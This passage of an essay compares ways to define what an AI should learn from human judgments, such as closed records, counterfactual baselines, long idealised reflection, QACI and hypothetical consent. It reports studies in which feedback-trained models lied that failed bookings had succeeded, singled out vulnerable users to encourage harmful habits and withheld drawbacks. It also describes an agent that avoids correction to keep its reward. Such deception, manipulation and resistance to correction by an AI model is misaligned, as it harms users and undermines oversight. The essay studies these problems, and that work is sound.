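Their alternative, direct learning, treats judgments as evidence about a fixed intention. The agent can't change what the user intended, so its only reason to influence the user's judgments is to make them more informative, though it could still do so unpleasantly, such as by interrogating the user. But direct learning needs a formula for how likely a person with a given intention is to make each judgment. The designer has to supply it because, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed, you can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone. A common choice assumes that people are roughly rational, which doesn't describe someone the AI has misled. With the wrong formula, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as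 uninformative.

The counterfactual approach avoids the formula because it predicts what people would say, not what lies behind it. But it needs a correct causal model of a world that didn't happen. Everitt and colleagues say an agent can learn one if the mechanisms that produce people's judgments are stable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. This is plausible for a robot on a grid. But after a chatbot has talked to someone every day for ten years, that person's life may have little in common with what it would have been in the baseline.

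Developers can test such predictions by giving the baseline assistant to a random group of users, as drug trials give some patients a placebo. Like Dandekar and colleagues' crash video, this measures only the average shift. If the baseline is a world where nobody ever switched the AI on, the control group has to avoid both the AI and everyone it has influenced, which may be impossible for a popular product.

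### What people learn from the AI

Even a perfect causal model would leave out what people learn with the AI's help. Suppose a user learns from a chatbot that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, and then prefers answers that warn about drug interactions. If the baseline is an AI that nobody switched on, the user would never have learned this, so the target still follows the uninformed preference. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if the baseline would not have led to it. For example, a user might object to a fault that the baseline would never have shown.

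A more generous baseline would help, such as an assistant that answers factual questions accurately and never argues for anything. The target would then include what users learn from it. But facts can persuade too, and choosing which ones to mention also influences users, so whoever picks the baseline is deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest letting people replace the learning process itself in case the target turns out badly. The agent would plan as if no replacement were coming, so it would have no reason to prevent one.

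### Whether closing the record is enough

A closed record of judgments gives the same protection against changes to the target as hypothetical responses do, and it takes much less work because it needs no model of a world that didn't happen. But it doesn't cover cases nobody judged, and it fixes people's opinions as they were when it closed. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, an AI that serves the record keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues point out that collecting a new record later may not help, because by then Bob may ask for more of the same.

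If the record can be replaced, an AI that plans ahead also has a reason to prevent that. In the rocks and diamonds example, the agent judges the future by its current reward. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. It collects diamonds if it ignores that effect when planning.

A fixed target doesn't stop the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this original wish encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his new opinion doesn't count. A counterfactual target has the same problem, since Derek would have kept his ambition if he had never met the AI. Making a target uninfluenceable removes the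 incentive to change people so that the target becomes easier to satisfy, but not the incentive to change them as a means of satisfying it.

A value-learning target can discourage an AI from influencing the judgments it learns from if the target includes judgments about that influence. A closed record can include people's statements today that they don't want an assistant to change their opinions secretly. But the record will miss forms of influence they haven't thought of, as in Spizzirri's example of an assistant that gets better at building rapport.

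A closed record seems better for a narrow task lasting a few months, because people's views will change little and a causal model could easily introduce more errors than it removes. The case for a baseline is stronger when people use an assistant for years and its influence is large enough to matter.

### What training on users' feedback produces

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. When a booking failed, the model learned to say that it had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error. After the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, it mostly stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits.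 The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage their habits, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

Most of this behaviour exploited the simulated users' existing weaknesses without changing their standards. An exception was a set of conversations with users who were undecided about trying something harmful, such as cigarettes. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. Their experiments show that training can find such strategies when they raise ratings, but not how often they would raise real users' ratings.

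It is also unclear how much of the flattery in real chatbots comes from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found flattery in models before such training, and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

### How far AI moves people's opinions

Real people change their minds after talking to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems and human persuaders, who argued for policies in text conversations of about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 12.9 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised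 donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

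Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among people who answered again, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The timing of a rating therefore matters, because people usually rate chatbots during or just after a conversation, when the chatbots' influence is strongest.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied unsolicited persuasion by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. With some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. With others, it behaved normally for eight weeks, after which some of them had one openly persuasive conversation.

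| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, though the shift on the full attitude scale just passes the researchers' planned test. If a developer follows the majority, a 1-point shift can reverse a verdict only when less than 51% of people supported it, while a 21-point shift can reverse one that had up to 71% support.

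Covert argument did little partly because it was rare. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who heard an argument, and those whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more arguments without changing their views more. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately.

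People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. That reaction would limit a company that secretly promotes a policy, but it wouldn't discourage an AI from making people more satisfied with the AI itself.

These results are reassuring about political opinions, but less so about the judgments that chatbots learn from. Users seldom discuss basic income with a chatbot, but they can form views about what a good answer looks like in every conversation. In the four weeks before the persuasion began, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, though the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so something else may have caused the rise. The covert chatbot also followed a cautious written instruction, whereas training on users' ratings would reinforce whatever behavior earned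 high ratings.

### Judging by the preferences people end up with

Some influence is welcome, and people often recognise its value only afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore propose judging a course of events $\tau$ by the preferences $\theta_T$ that the person has at the end of it. Their condition is

$$D(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures how far the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative, and $\varepsilon$ is the most regret the developer will accept. The user who learned about drug interactions passes this test, since they are glad to know. Derek the unhappy poet fails it.

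Bob also passes, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he approves of how he became one. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI that simply maximises final preferences has "carte blanche" to influence people. Kanwal and Tran make endorsement only one of five conditions. The other four require the AI to avoid setting short-term wants against deeper values, to avoid making people's factual beliefs less accurate, to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, and to limit its influence. They measure influence as the difference between the person's expected preferences and those expected under a baseline policy, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one time.

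The cap protects Bob, but it again requires a baseline and a causal model. It uses them more sensibly than a purely counterfactual target does, because the person's new preferences count as long as the AI hasn't moved them too far. The baseline can also vary with the setting. For a teaching assistant, it could be a human tutor, so that the cap allows ordinary learning. Kanwal and Tran admit that staying close to a baseline without the AI is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction. They also don't say how large any of the limits should be.

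Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule that needs no cap. The AI may follow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person has or could come to have. This protects Bob, because he currently objects to the conversion. But when a person's possible preferences disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only policy the rule allows.

A cap on an AI's influence works only as well as developers can measure that influence. They can measure it most reliably as an average difference between groups, but an average can hide large effects on a few people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained singled out 2% of users. If an AI shifts those users' opinions by 50 points and nobody else's, the average shift is 1 point, the same as if it had shifted everyone's by 1 point.

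## What people would judge after long reflection

People with years to think and plenty of help could notice much of an AI's influence on their opinions and correct mistakes that an hour in a library wouldn't reveal. This makes the idealised response, $J_H(x, C^*)$, an appealing target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy of targeting it indirect normativity.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on the wishes people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster, and were closer to the people they wish they were. The proposal does not specify exactly who would do the thinking, about what, or for how long. An early critic also saw no reason to expect agreement, since small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions. Later proposals are more exact, which makes it easier to see where they could fail.

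### A modelled person with vast resources

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Christiano did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. The definition has three steps:

1. Write down a mathematical model of one person's brain.
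2. Specify an environment, also in mathematical terms, where this person has powerful computers and a very long time to think.
3. Take whatever utility function the person finally settles on as the AI's goal.

The AI would estimate the person's conclusion without running the model through centuries of thought. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "let $n$ be the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$". No computer could count these primes, but mathematicians can estimate that about one in every $9 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below $2^{2^{100}}$ is prime. The comparison makes the AI's estimate seem more reliable than it is, because a theorem limits the error in the estimate of the primes, and nobody has such a theorem for people.

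The definition holds the brain model and the environment fixed. Everything that happens to the person after the model starts is hypothetical. The result is a mathematical fact, so the AI cannot influence the target.

The main weakness is that developers make moral choices when they write the model. The blog post gives the example of hunger, which makes people think less clearly and be less charitable. That is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people care about others. Developers must also choose the person, their starting age, the surroundings and the running time, any of which might change the result. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* likes the 2012 definition because it assumes little about the nature of morality, but also thinks that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, including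 the status games they take part in. Someone who spends centuries alone with a computer is no longer in that environment.

Christiano later gave two reasons for moving to a different definition. The more important one was that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason about anything so abstract. Such an AI would be dangerous and have no useful estimate of its goal. His lesser worry was that the modelled people live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

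Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* suggests having the idealised person judge the AI's possible actions instead of whole possible worlds, which would shorten the reflection. Evaluating a world might require people to think for so long that they became very different, but to evaluate an action they need only be as wise as the AI, since consequences that the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice.

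### A chain of people in realistic futures

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to make an AI report honestly what it knows. In its main example, an AI guarding a diamond may know that a thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, while the people watching the video see nothing wrong. If developers could get honest answers to simple questions like "Is the diamond still there?", they could use those answers to define a goal.

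Simple questions aren't enough for judging the distant future. For example, people today may lack the concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. The 2021 proposal therefore has them pass the decision on:

1. A person asks the AI about the futures it is considering, and says how good each would be for them over the next 24 hours.
2. The person also chooses whose judgment to trust among the people in those futures. By default this is a near-future version of themselves, but it could be someone wiser.
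3. The chosen person picks the next delegate in the same way, and this repeats many times.
4. Eventually the delegates understand enough to judge the far future, and their opinions determine what the AI aims for.

This version holds fixed the person at the start and the AI's predictions about possible futures. Nearly all the delegates are counterfactual, because only one of the futures will happen. Christiano prefers this version because it relies on predictions about people and what happens to them, which a power-seeking AI should be able to make anyway. The delegates also live in the real world of their future, where their AI protects them. They can set up a simulated philosopher if they want to consult one.

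The chain gives some protection against manipulation. Suppose the AI could show the person any of 1,000 adverts tomorrow, and one would convert them to the AI's favourite cause. The person today can't tell how the adverts would affect them, so they would trust all 1,000 future selves equally. The converted self's judgment would get a thousandth of the total weight, whichever advert the AI shows. But this protection works only against unusual influences. If people talk to flattering chatbots in every future the AI considers, all of the future selves will have been flattered.

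Choosing the delegate who looks wisest is itself risky because the search may turn up someone who is unusually likely to choose badly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it may be better to delegate to a range of people in such cases. The outcome also depends on who delegates first. A commenter on *How is ARC planning to use ELK* points out that some people want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change that desire. They would presumably delegate to people who feel the same way.

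Wei Dai objected that the chain may end in futures that the AI considers very unlikely. If each person delegates to somebody in a future with a 10% chance of following from their own, the tenth delegate's future has a probability of one in ten billion. An AI doesn't need to understand such futures to gain power, and they may have strange features that make the people in them hard to predict. Christiano replied that people should delegate to others who are very similar to those who will actually exist. The AI would also reason about them abstractly, without predicting their specific statements. This reduces the problem but limits how far the delegates can advance beyond ordinary people.

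### A question file with different contents

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), starts with something that really happens.

1. The AI generates a large file of random text, called the question, and sends it to a user's computer.
2. The user thinks about the file for a day and sends back another file, the answer.
3. Only then does the AI begin to pursue a goal, which depends on what the user would have answered if the question file had been different.

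The first imagined question might ask for a utility function that represents human values. Each answer becomes the next question, until the user marks an answer as final. A chain of 3,650 such days contains ten years of work, but the user never ages more than a day. As in Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, each question reaches the same unaltered person, but here it can include everything the user worked out on earlier imagined days.

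Leake and Persson turn this into mathematics. A formula can't simply refer to "the file on the user's laptop", so theirs searches through possible universes for a pair of programs, $f$ and $g$. Write $\omega$ for the state of the world, $q$ for the question file and $\tau$ for everything else. The programs must satisfy

$$f(\omega) = (q, \tau) \qquad\qquad g(q', \tau) = \omega'$$

so $f$ separates the file from the rest of the world, and $g$ puts a different file $q'$ in its place. The formula then follows the changed world $\omega'$ forward until it finds an answer with the right digital signature. It gives more weight to programs that are simple and fast, and to changed worlds that share more of their past with the real one. The final answer is a piece of mathematics that scores each of the AI's possible actions between 0 and 1.

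QACI holds fixed the user and everything that happened before the question arrived. Its counterfactual changes only the contents of one file and whatever follows from that change. The user answers before the AI starts to pursue its goal, so the AI can't influence them.

Most of the risk lies in finding the file. The formula could pick out the wrong string of bits, or $g$ could change other things when it replaces the file. An adversary could also create copies of the question elsewhere to substitute their own answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by having the formula prefer the match closest in time, but nobody knows whether that is enough. Christiano's main reason for leaving the 2012 definition seems to apply here too, because an AI may become powerful before it can make sensible guesses about a formula that ranges over possible universes.

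### People who realise that they are hypothetical

In the 2012 version, the modelled person would almost certainly notice that they aren't living an ordinary life. In QACI, the user can tell from the file. The real question is random, while Leake and Persson's example of an imagined one is "return a good scoring of actions". That sentence has 32 characters, or 256 bits, so a random file would begin with it about once in $10^{77}$. A user who reads it can be practically certain that the day they are living through is imaginary.

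QACI partly depends on this, since the user has to know when to start work. But the knowledge can also change the user's judgments, which is the conditional fallacy again. Suppose the question is how much the AI should protect people's free time. A user who normally cares about their evenings, but now believes they will never have another one, may answer carelessly or refuse to answer.

Christiano wanted the 2021 version to avoid the problem. Ideally, no delegate would ever conclude from their surroundings that their AI would not really have brought about such a world, and that they must therefore be one of the people who define its goal. Wei Dai asked how one could then get advice about the present from a distant delegate who is focused on their own life. The obvious method is to copy the delegate into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but then the copy knows that it isn't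 in the real world.

Christiano proposes asking delegates only what they want for their own future, much as they would instruct their own AI. If they ask for something the AI can't provide because it failed to gather enough resources years earlier, that future counts against the AI's early choices, and the AI picks a different future. The delegates don't have to evaluate their whole situation or know that anyone is comparing it with other situations.

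Christiano doubts that the strong form of this approach can work. Suppose some delegates discover that their AI secured their comfortable lives by ruining another country. If they say they regret it, the AI will choose another future and they will never exist, so they may claim to be satisfied. People might also look for signs that a future is their own and prefer it for that reason, and then the AI couldn't learn which futures to avoid. Christiano has no clear solution, but thinks many other ways of defining values have this problem to a greater degree.

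### Why idealised judgments should count

These proposals assume that a better-informed judgment is a better target. David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges this assumption for anyone who thinks our responses make things valuable. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it.

Enoch compares idealising to looking after a watch. We charge the battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a fault. Similarly, it makes sense to give the rater an hour if there is an independent fact about which answer is better. But if the rater's response is what makes an answer better, the response after two minutes should be good enough.

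Enoch concludes that people who base values on responses face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual responses, but these give the wrong verdicts. Idealised responses give more plausible verdicts, but the natural reason for preferring them is that they track facts that don't depend on responses. Enoch doesn't think plausible verdicts are a sufficient reason to idealise, since one could construct many theories that fit the same verdicts.

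Sobel replies that idealising is meant to ensure that people desire the options as they really are. The hurried rater wants an answer backed by a real study, which Answer B is not. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream works in the same way. The testers have the person rinse their mouth between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order, so that the person gets an accurate impression of each flavour. The test doesn't require an independent fact about which flavour the person ought to like, and the testers can run it without knowing what result to expect.

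Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose idealised desires to get the verdicts they wanted, because it is so hard to work out what a highly idealised person would want. Enoch disagreed in a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Enoch had conceded in the original article that the objection doesn't defeat people who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

Sobel's argument is a good defence of the hour in the library, because that hour shows the rater what B is. It gives less support to centuries of reflection or to greater intelligence, because most of that isn't needed to form an accurate impression of two answers. An accurate impression of every option may not be possible. In earlier work, Sobel argued that nobody could sample all their possible first kisses, because after one, a person can no longer experience another as someone who has never been kissed.

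The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the related example of Alfred, who takes a robot dog to the park because he believes it is a conscious puppy. Full information corrects this mistake because Alfred already wants to make a puppy happy. But people can't work out from information alone how to weigh one thing they value for its own sake against another, and long reflection is supposed to settle such conflicts too.

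### When the order of reflection decides

Suppose a patient with an incurable disease asks a chatbot about treatments, but not about how long they are likely to live. $H$ has to judge whether the chatbot should mention life expectancy anyway. Two accurate memoirs are relevant, one by a patient who was glad to know and one by a patient who wishes nobody had said anything.

In a made-up model, $H$'s leaning runs from −1 (leave it out) to 1 (mention it) and starts at 0. Each memoir moves $H$ by 0.4 towards the side it supports, or by 0.2 if $H$ already leans the other way and so reads it more critically.

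| Order of reading | After the first memoir | After the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Glad to know", then "sorry to know" | 0.4 | 0.2 | Mention it |
| "Sorry to know", then "glad to know" | −0.4 | −0.2 | Leave it out |

Both versions of $H$ have the same information, neither has made a factual mistake, and neither reading order is better than the other. More reflection doesn't make them agree. If each version keeps rereading the memoirs in its original order, they stand at 0.8 and −0.8 after four rounds.

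The order doesn't always matter. Suppose the memoirs move an undecided reader by $a$ and $b$, with $a$ larger, and a reader who leans the other way by half as much. Reading the stronger one first leaves $H$ at $a - b/2$, which is on its side. Reading the weaker one first leaves $H$ at $a/2 - b$, which is on the stronger memoir's side only if

$$a > 2b$$

In this model, the two orders agree when one consideration is more than twice as persuasive as the other. Carlsmith similarly expects people's possible idealised selves to agree about some things; for example, very few of them would want to devote their lives to eating bricks.

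One could tell each version of $H$ about the other and let them reconsider. Some people would then conclude that either answer is acceptable, which seems sensible. But a version of $H$ who has become firmly convinced might instead think they were lucky to have read the right book first, and they can't unread that book to consider the question afresh.

"What $H$ would judge after full reflection" therefore doesn't always pick out a verdict. A developer could specify an order of reflection, but the verdict would then depend on the developer's choice and not on $H$'s values. Or the developer could accept only the verdicts that every good order reaches, which leaves the life-expectancy question without an answer. If the right verdict is $H$'s own considered judgment, that may be the correct result, because $H$ has no considered judgment on this question. But if there is an independent fact about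 what the patient should hear, a version of $H$ can reflect perfectly well and still be wrong. The definition gives no way to tell which version that is, so idealised responses would not reliably match the right verdicts.

### Who chooses the idealisation

Carlsmith's best guess about ethics used to be that value depends on what an idealised self would want. Carlsmith now has three worries about this view: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity. The memoirs are a mild case of indeterminacy. In Carlsmith's most extreme case, a version of Carlsmith with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy wants to create a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who would rather create a world of happy puppies. It may understand something that Carlsmith doesn't, or the improvements may have given it alien tastes.

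A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about its effects may regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it, the same person would think it had enlightened them. Somebody has to decide whether reading the novel is part of ideal reflection, which raises the worry about circularity.

The choice of reflection procedure could depend on $H$'s current views. But $H$ may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and may also be mistaken. Some people would choose to settle their beliefs early and never hear the other side. If the choice depends instead on what $H$ would think after ideal reflection, someone must first define ideal reflection. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by a vote under the best voting procedure. Requiring only that people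 endorse the procedure after going through it is far too easy a test, because a procedure that brainwashes people into wanting nothing but paperclips can also make them glad that they went through it.

Carlsmith worries about the passivity of people who always defer to a better version of themselves. Someone might think they should do whatever they would do with full information, and then get full information. If they ask what they would do now, the answer is that they would try to do what they should. They can't decide anything until they stop predicting what they would do and choose. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisers, and that people are free to reject their advice even if it is unanimous.

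In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that idealising is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't really work as a definition of it. He would use it in small steps, each supporting the next, to get people out of situations where they are too busy avoiding disaster to think well. After a few steps, the obvious improvements run out and the hard questions about values remain.

The passivity objection is weaker against a value-learning target than against a theory of how people should live, because an AI that works for someone is supposed to defer to them. Indeterminacy and circularity are more serious problems for developers, who have to specify a particular form of reflection in the target's definition before the AI can estimate its result.

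### More correction, fewer checks

More idealised conditions let people correct more of their mistakes, but they leave developers with fewer real judgments to compare with the AI's estimates.

| Target | Mistakes it can correct | What developers can check |
|---|---|---|
| One-step hypothetical | Those that a fact in the question would put right | A few answers from each person |
| An hour in a library | Those that looking up sources would reveal | Ratings of a random sample |
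| QACI | Those that years of work, a day at a time, would reveal | Single days, using trial questions |
| Chain of delegates | Those that much wiser successors would notice | The first few links, as those days arrive |
| The 2012 definition | Those that centuries of thought with vast resources would reveal | At most, whether the brain model predicts ordinary behaviour |

A random sample can include real judgments made after a single question or an hour in the library, but not after long reflection, because nobody ever reports the result of a thousand years of thought. The testers in Sobel's ice-cream test also don't know the result in advance, but they learn it when the taster names a flavour.

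Checking the early steps says little about the end of a long chain. Suppose developers test an AI's predictions of a single QACI day on 3,000 trial days and find no errors. An error rate of 0.1% per day is still possible. At that rate, the chance that a chain of 3,650 days contains no errors is

$$0.999^{3650} \approx 0.03$$

Most errors might do no harm, because the user could catch them on a later imagined day. Leake also suggests running fifty chains with different starting prompts and having another chain combine the results. Developers could partly test this by having real people each work for a day and pass a file to the next person. But the test would involve different people and far fewer days, so it couldn't show where one person's thinking would end up after ten years.

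A developer therefore has a reason to idealise only as much as is needed to correct the expected mistakes. An hour of reflection is enough for the drug question, and adding centuries would mainly make the prediction more prone to error. For the life-expectancy question, more reflection could make $H$ more confident while the verdict still depended just as much on which memoir came first.

People can also do much of the reflecting themselves. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a researcher describes the aim of alignment as giving people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while the AI keeps their options open. The researcher says every proposal they have seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad. Letting people reflect for themselves means the AI relies less on estimates of what they would judge after long reflection, but it still needs a target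 in the meantime. Keeping one option open often means closing another, and people may not yet have decided which they would rather keep.

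## Whether only a judgment actually given has authority

People take part in a decision when they do the reflecting behind it themselves, but not when an AI estimates what they would conclude. This suggests a moral case for recorded judgments, based on participation, that doesn't depend on how accurate predictions are. Suppose a polling company could predict every voter's choice without error. Cancelling the election and installing the predicted winner would save money and put the same person in office, but most people would object because nobody had voted. Similarly, people have a say in how a chatbot behaves when they rate its answers, but not when a model predicts their ratings.

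### Three jobs for raters

How strong this objection is depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne writes about raters' actual judgments, but each of Coyne's three roles also has implications for predicted judgments.

Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to review. Coyne finds this role in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a rough cut-off for choosing raters. The target is already hypothetical here, because it is what the designers would say about a case if they looked at it. A rater's vote is an estimate of what they would say, and they can overrule it. If a model predicts the designers' judgments better than raters do, the designers lose nothing by using the model.

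Raters may also supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about a community's standards, such as whether people find a word in a song offensive. A predicted answer can be evidence too, but it may only repeat evidence the developer already has. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. If a model's prediction replaces the third rater's vote and always matches the first rater's, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because the first rater decides every case.

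The objection matters most when raters exercise authority, meaning that their decision counts because of who made it. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but the public should have a say in whether the chatbot refuses. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions.

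If a company simulated a representative group and promised to obey it, no member of the public would decide anything, even though the arrangement might seem to meet both conditions. The company would also train the simulator and write its questions. Coyne argues that selecting raters for agreement with the designers, or overriding them when they disagree, removes the independence that authority requires. Control over a simulator threatens that independence at least as much. If the company then announced that the public had decided, it would shift responsibility for any harm onto people who had done nothing.

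### Hypothetical contracts and hypothetical consent

Philosophers have argued about this problem since John Rawls defended two principles of justice partly because people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin (1973) replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. Perhaps the winner would have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the possibility before the game, but he never made that commitment. The hypothetical agreement only draws attention to how fair the solution is, and the argument for abandoning the hand has to rest on that fairness. If the winner would have agreed only because he was eager to play, the hypothetical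 agreement doesn't even suggest that the solution is fair.

In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should force a sale at $100 on Wednesday. An AI would be acting similarly to a court that did so if it overrode what $H$ says now by citing what $H$ would say under other conditions. The AI would have more justification if $H$ would know more under those conditions, whereas the owner knew less on Monday, but $H$ hasn't agreed to be overridden on that basis either. On Dworkin's argument, the AI has to rely on the reasons that would have persuaded $H$, and it can usually tell $H$ what they are.

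Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds someone unconscious and bleeding. If the patient would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify it, because the patient was already inclined towards it at the time and loses nothing by not being consulted.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent using cases like this one. One objection is that the consent adds nothing to the justification, since the patient's reasons for agreeing, such as wanting to live, already justify the transfusion. Enoch replies by comparing two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion. One would agree to it, while the other, a Christian Scientist, would refuse it on religious grounds. The doctor has a reason to hesitate only about the Christian Scientist, even if the doctor thinks the religion is mistaken. A different deep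 commitment that led to refusal would matter just as much, so the refusal itself seems to count, and not only the reasons behind it.

Enoch then separates two reasons for seeking consent. One is nonalienation, which means not treating people in ways that conflict with their deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the last say about one's own affairs. If Enoch's daughter withholds the salt at dinner for the sake of his health, no deep commitment of his is at stake, but the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern about nonalienation, but never the one about sovereignty. Sovereignty is central in politics, and a dictatorship would violate it even if it suited everyone's deep commitments. This explains what is wrong with cancelling the election.

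Someone can correctly predict that a person would agree to something and still not have their permission. In an example Enoch credits to Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An assistant with access to someone's email or bank account could easily make the mistake of acting on predicted consent without asking.

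A hypothetical target can avoid the mistake if it includes the right question. The colleague would say no to "May I borrow your book without asking?", so an AI that predicted this answer would know to ask. A hypothetical target can therefore include a person's wish to be asked about their own affairs. The problem is harder when many people disagree, because somebody must choose the target for all of them, and predicted answers can't give a company the right to make that choice.

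### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Hospitals already act on hypothetical responses. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when doctors need one. In many countries a surrogate, usually a relative, must then decide as the patient would have done. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgment, into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer.

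Surrogates often get the counterfactual question wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and surrogates predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. The evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand helps. It didn't help in these studies, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which median agreement was 71%, includes a 1994 study where surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

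Even high agreement between surrogates and patients may reflect little knowledge of the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered imagined strokes. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Over four scenarios, agreement was 76.5%. The scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

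Shalowitz and colleagues compared the accuracy of surrogates with that of a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. But the rule makes the same prediction for everyone in the same condition, so it is wrong about every patient with a minority view.

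None of these studies could check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient wanted at the time. They used answers that people gave in advance, which can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Such changes are a problem for written directives and any other closed record, as well as for predictions.

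A more recent proposal is the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the footprint contains evidence of what the patient wants, people should read that evidence directly, with its context. If it contains none, the model produces plausible answers based at best on what similar people prefer.

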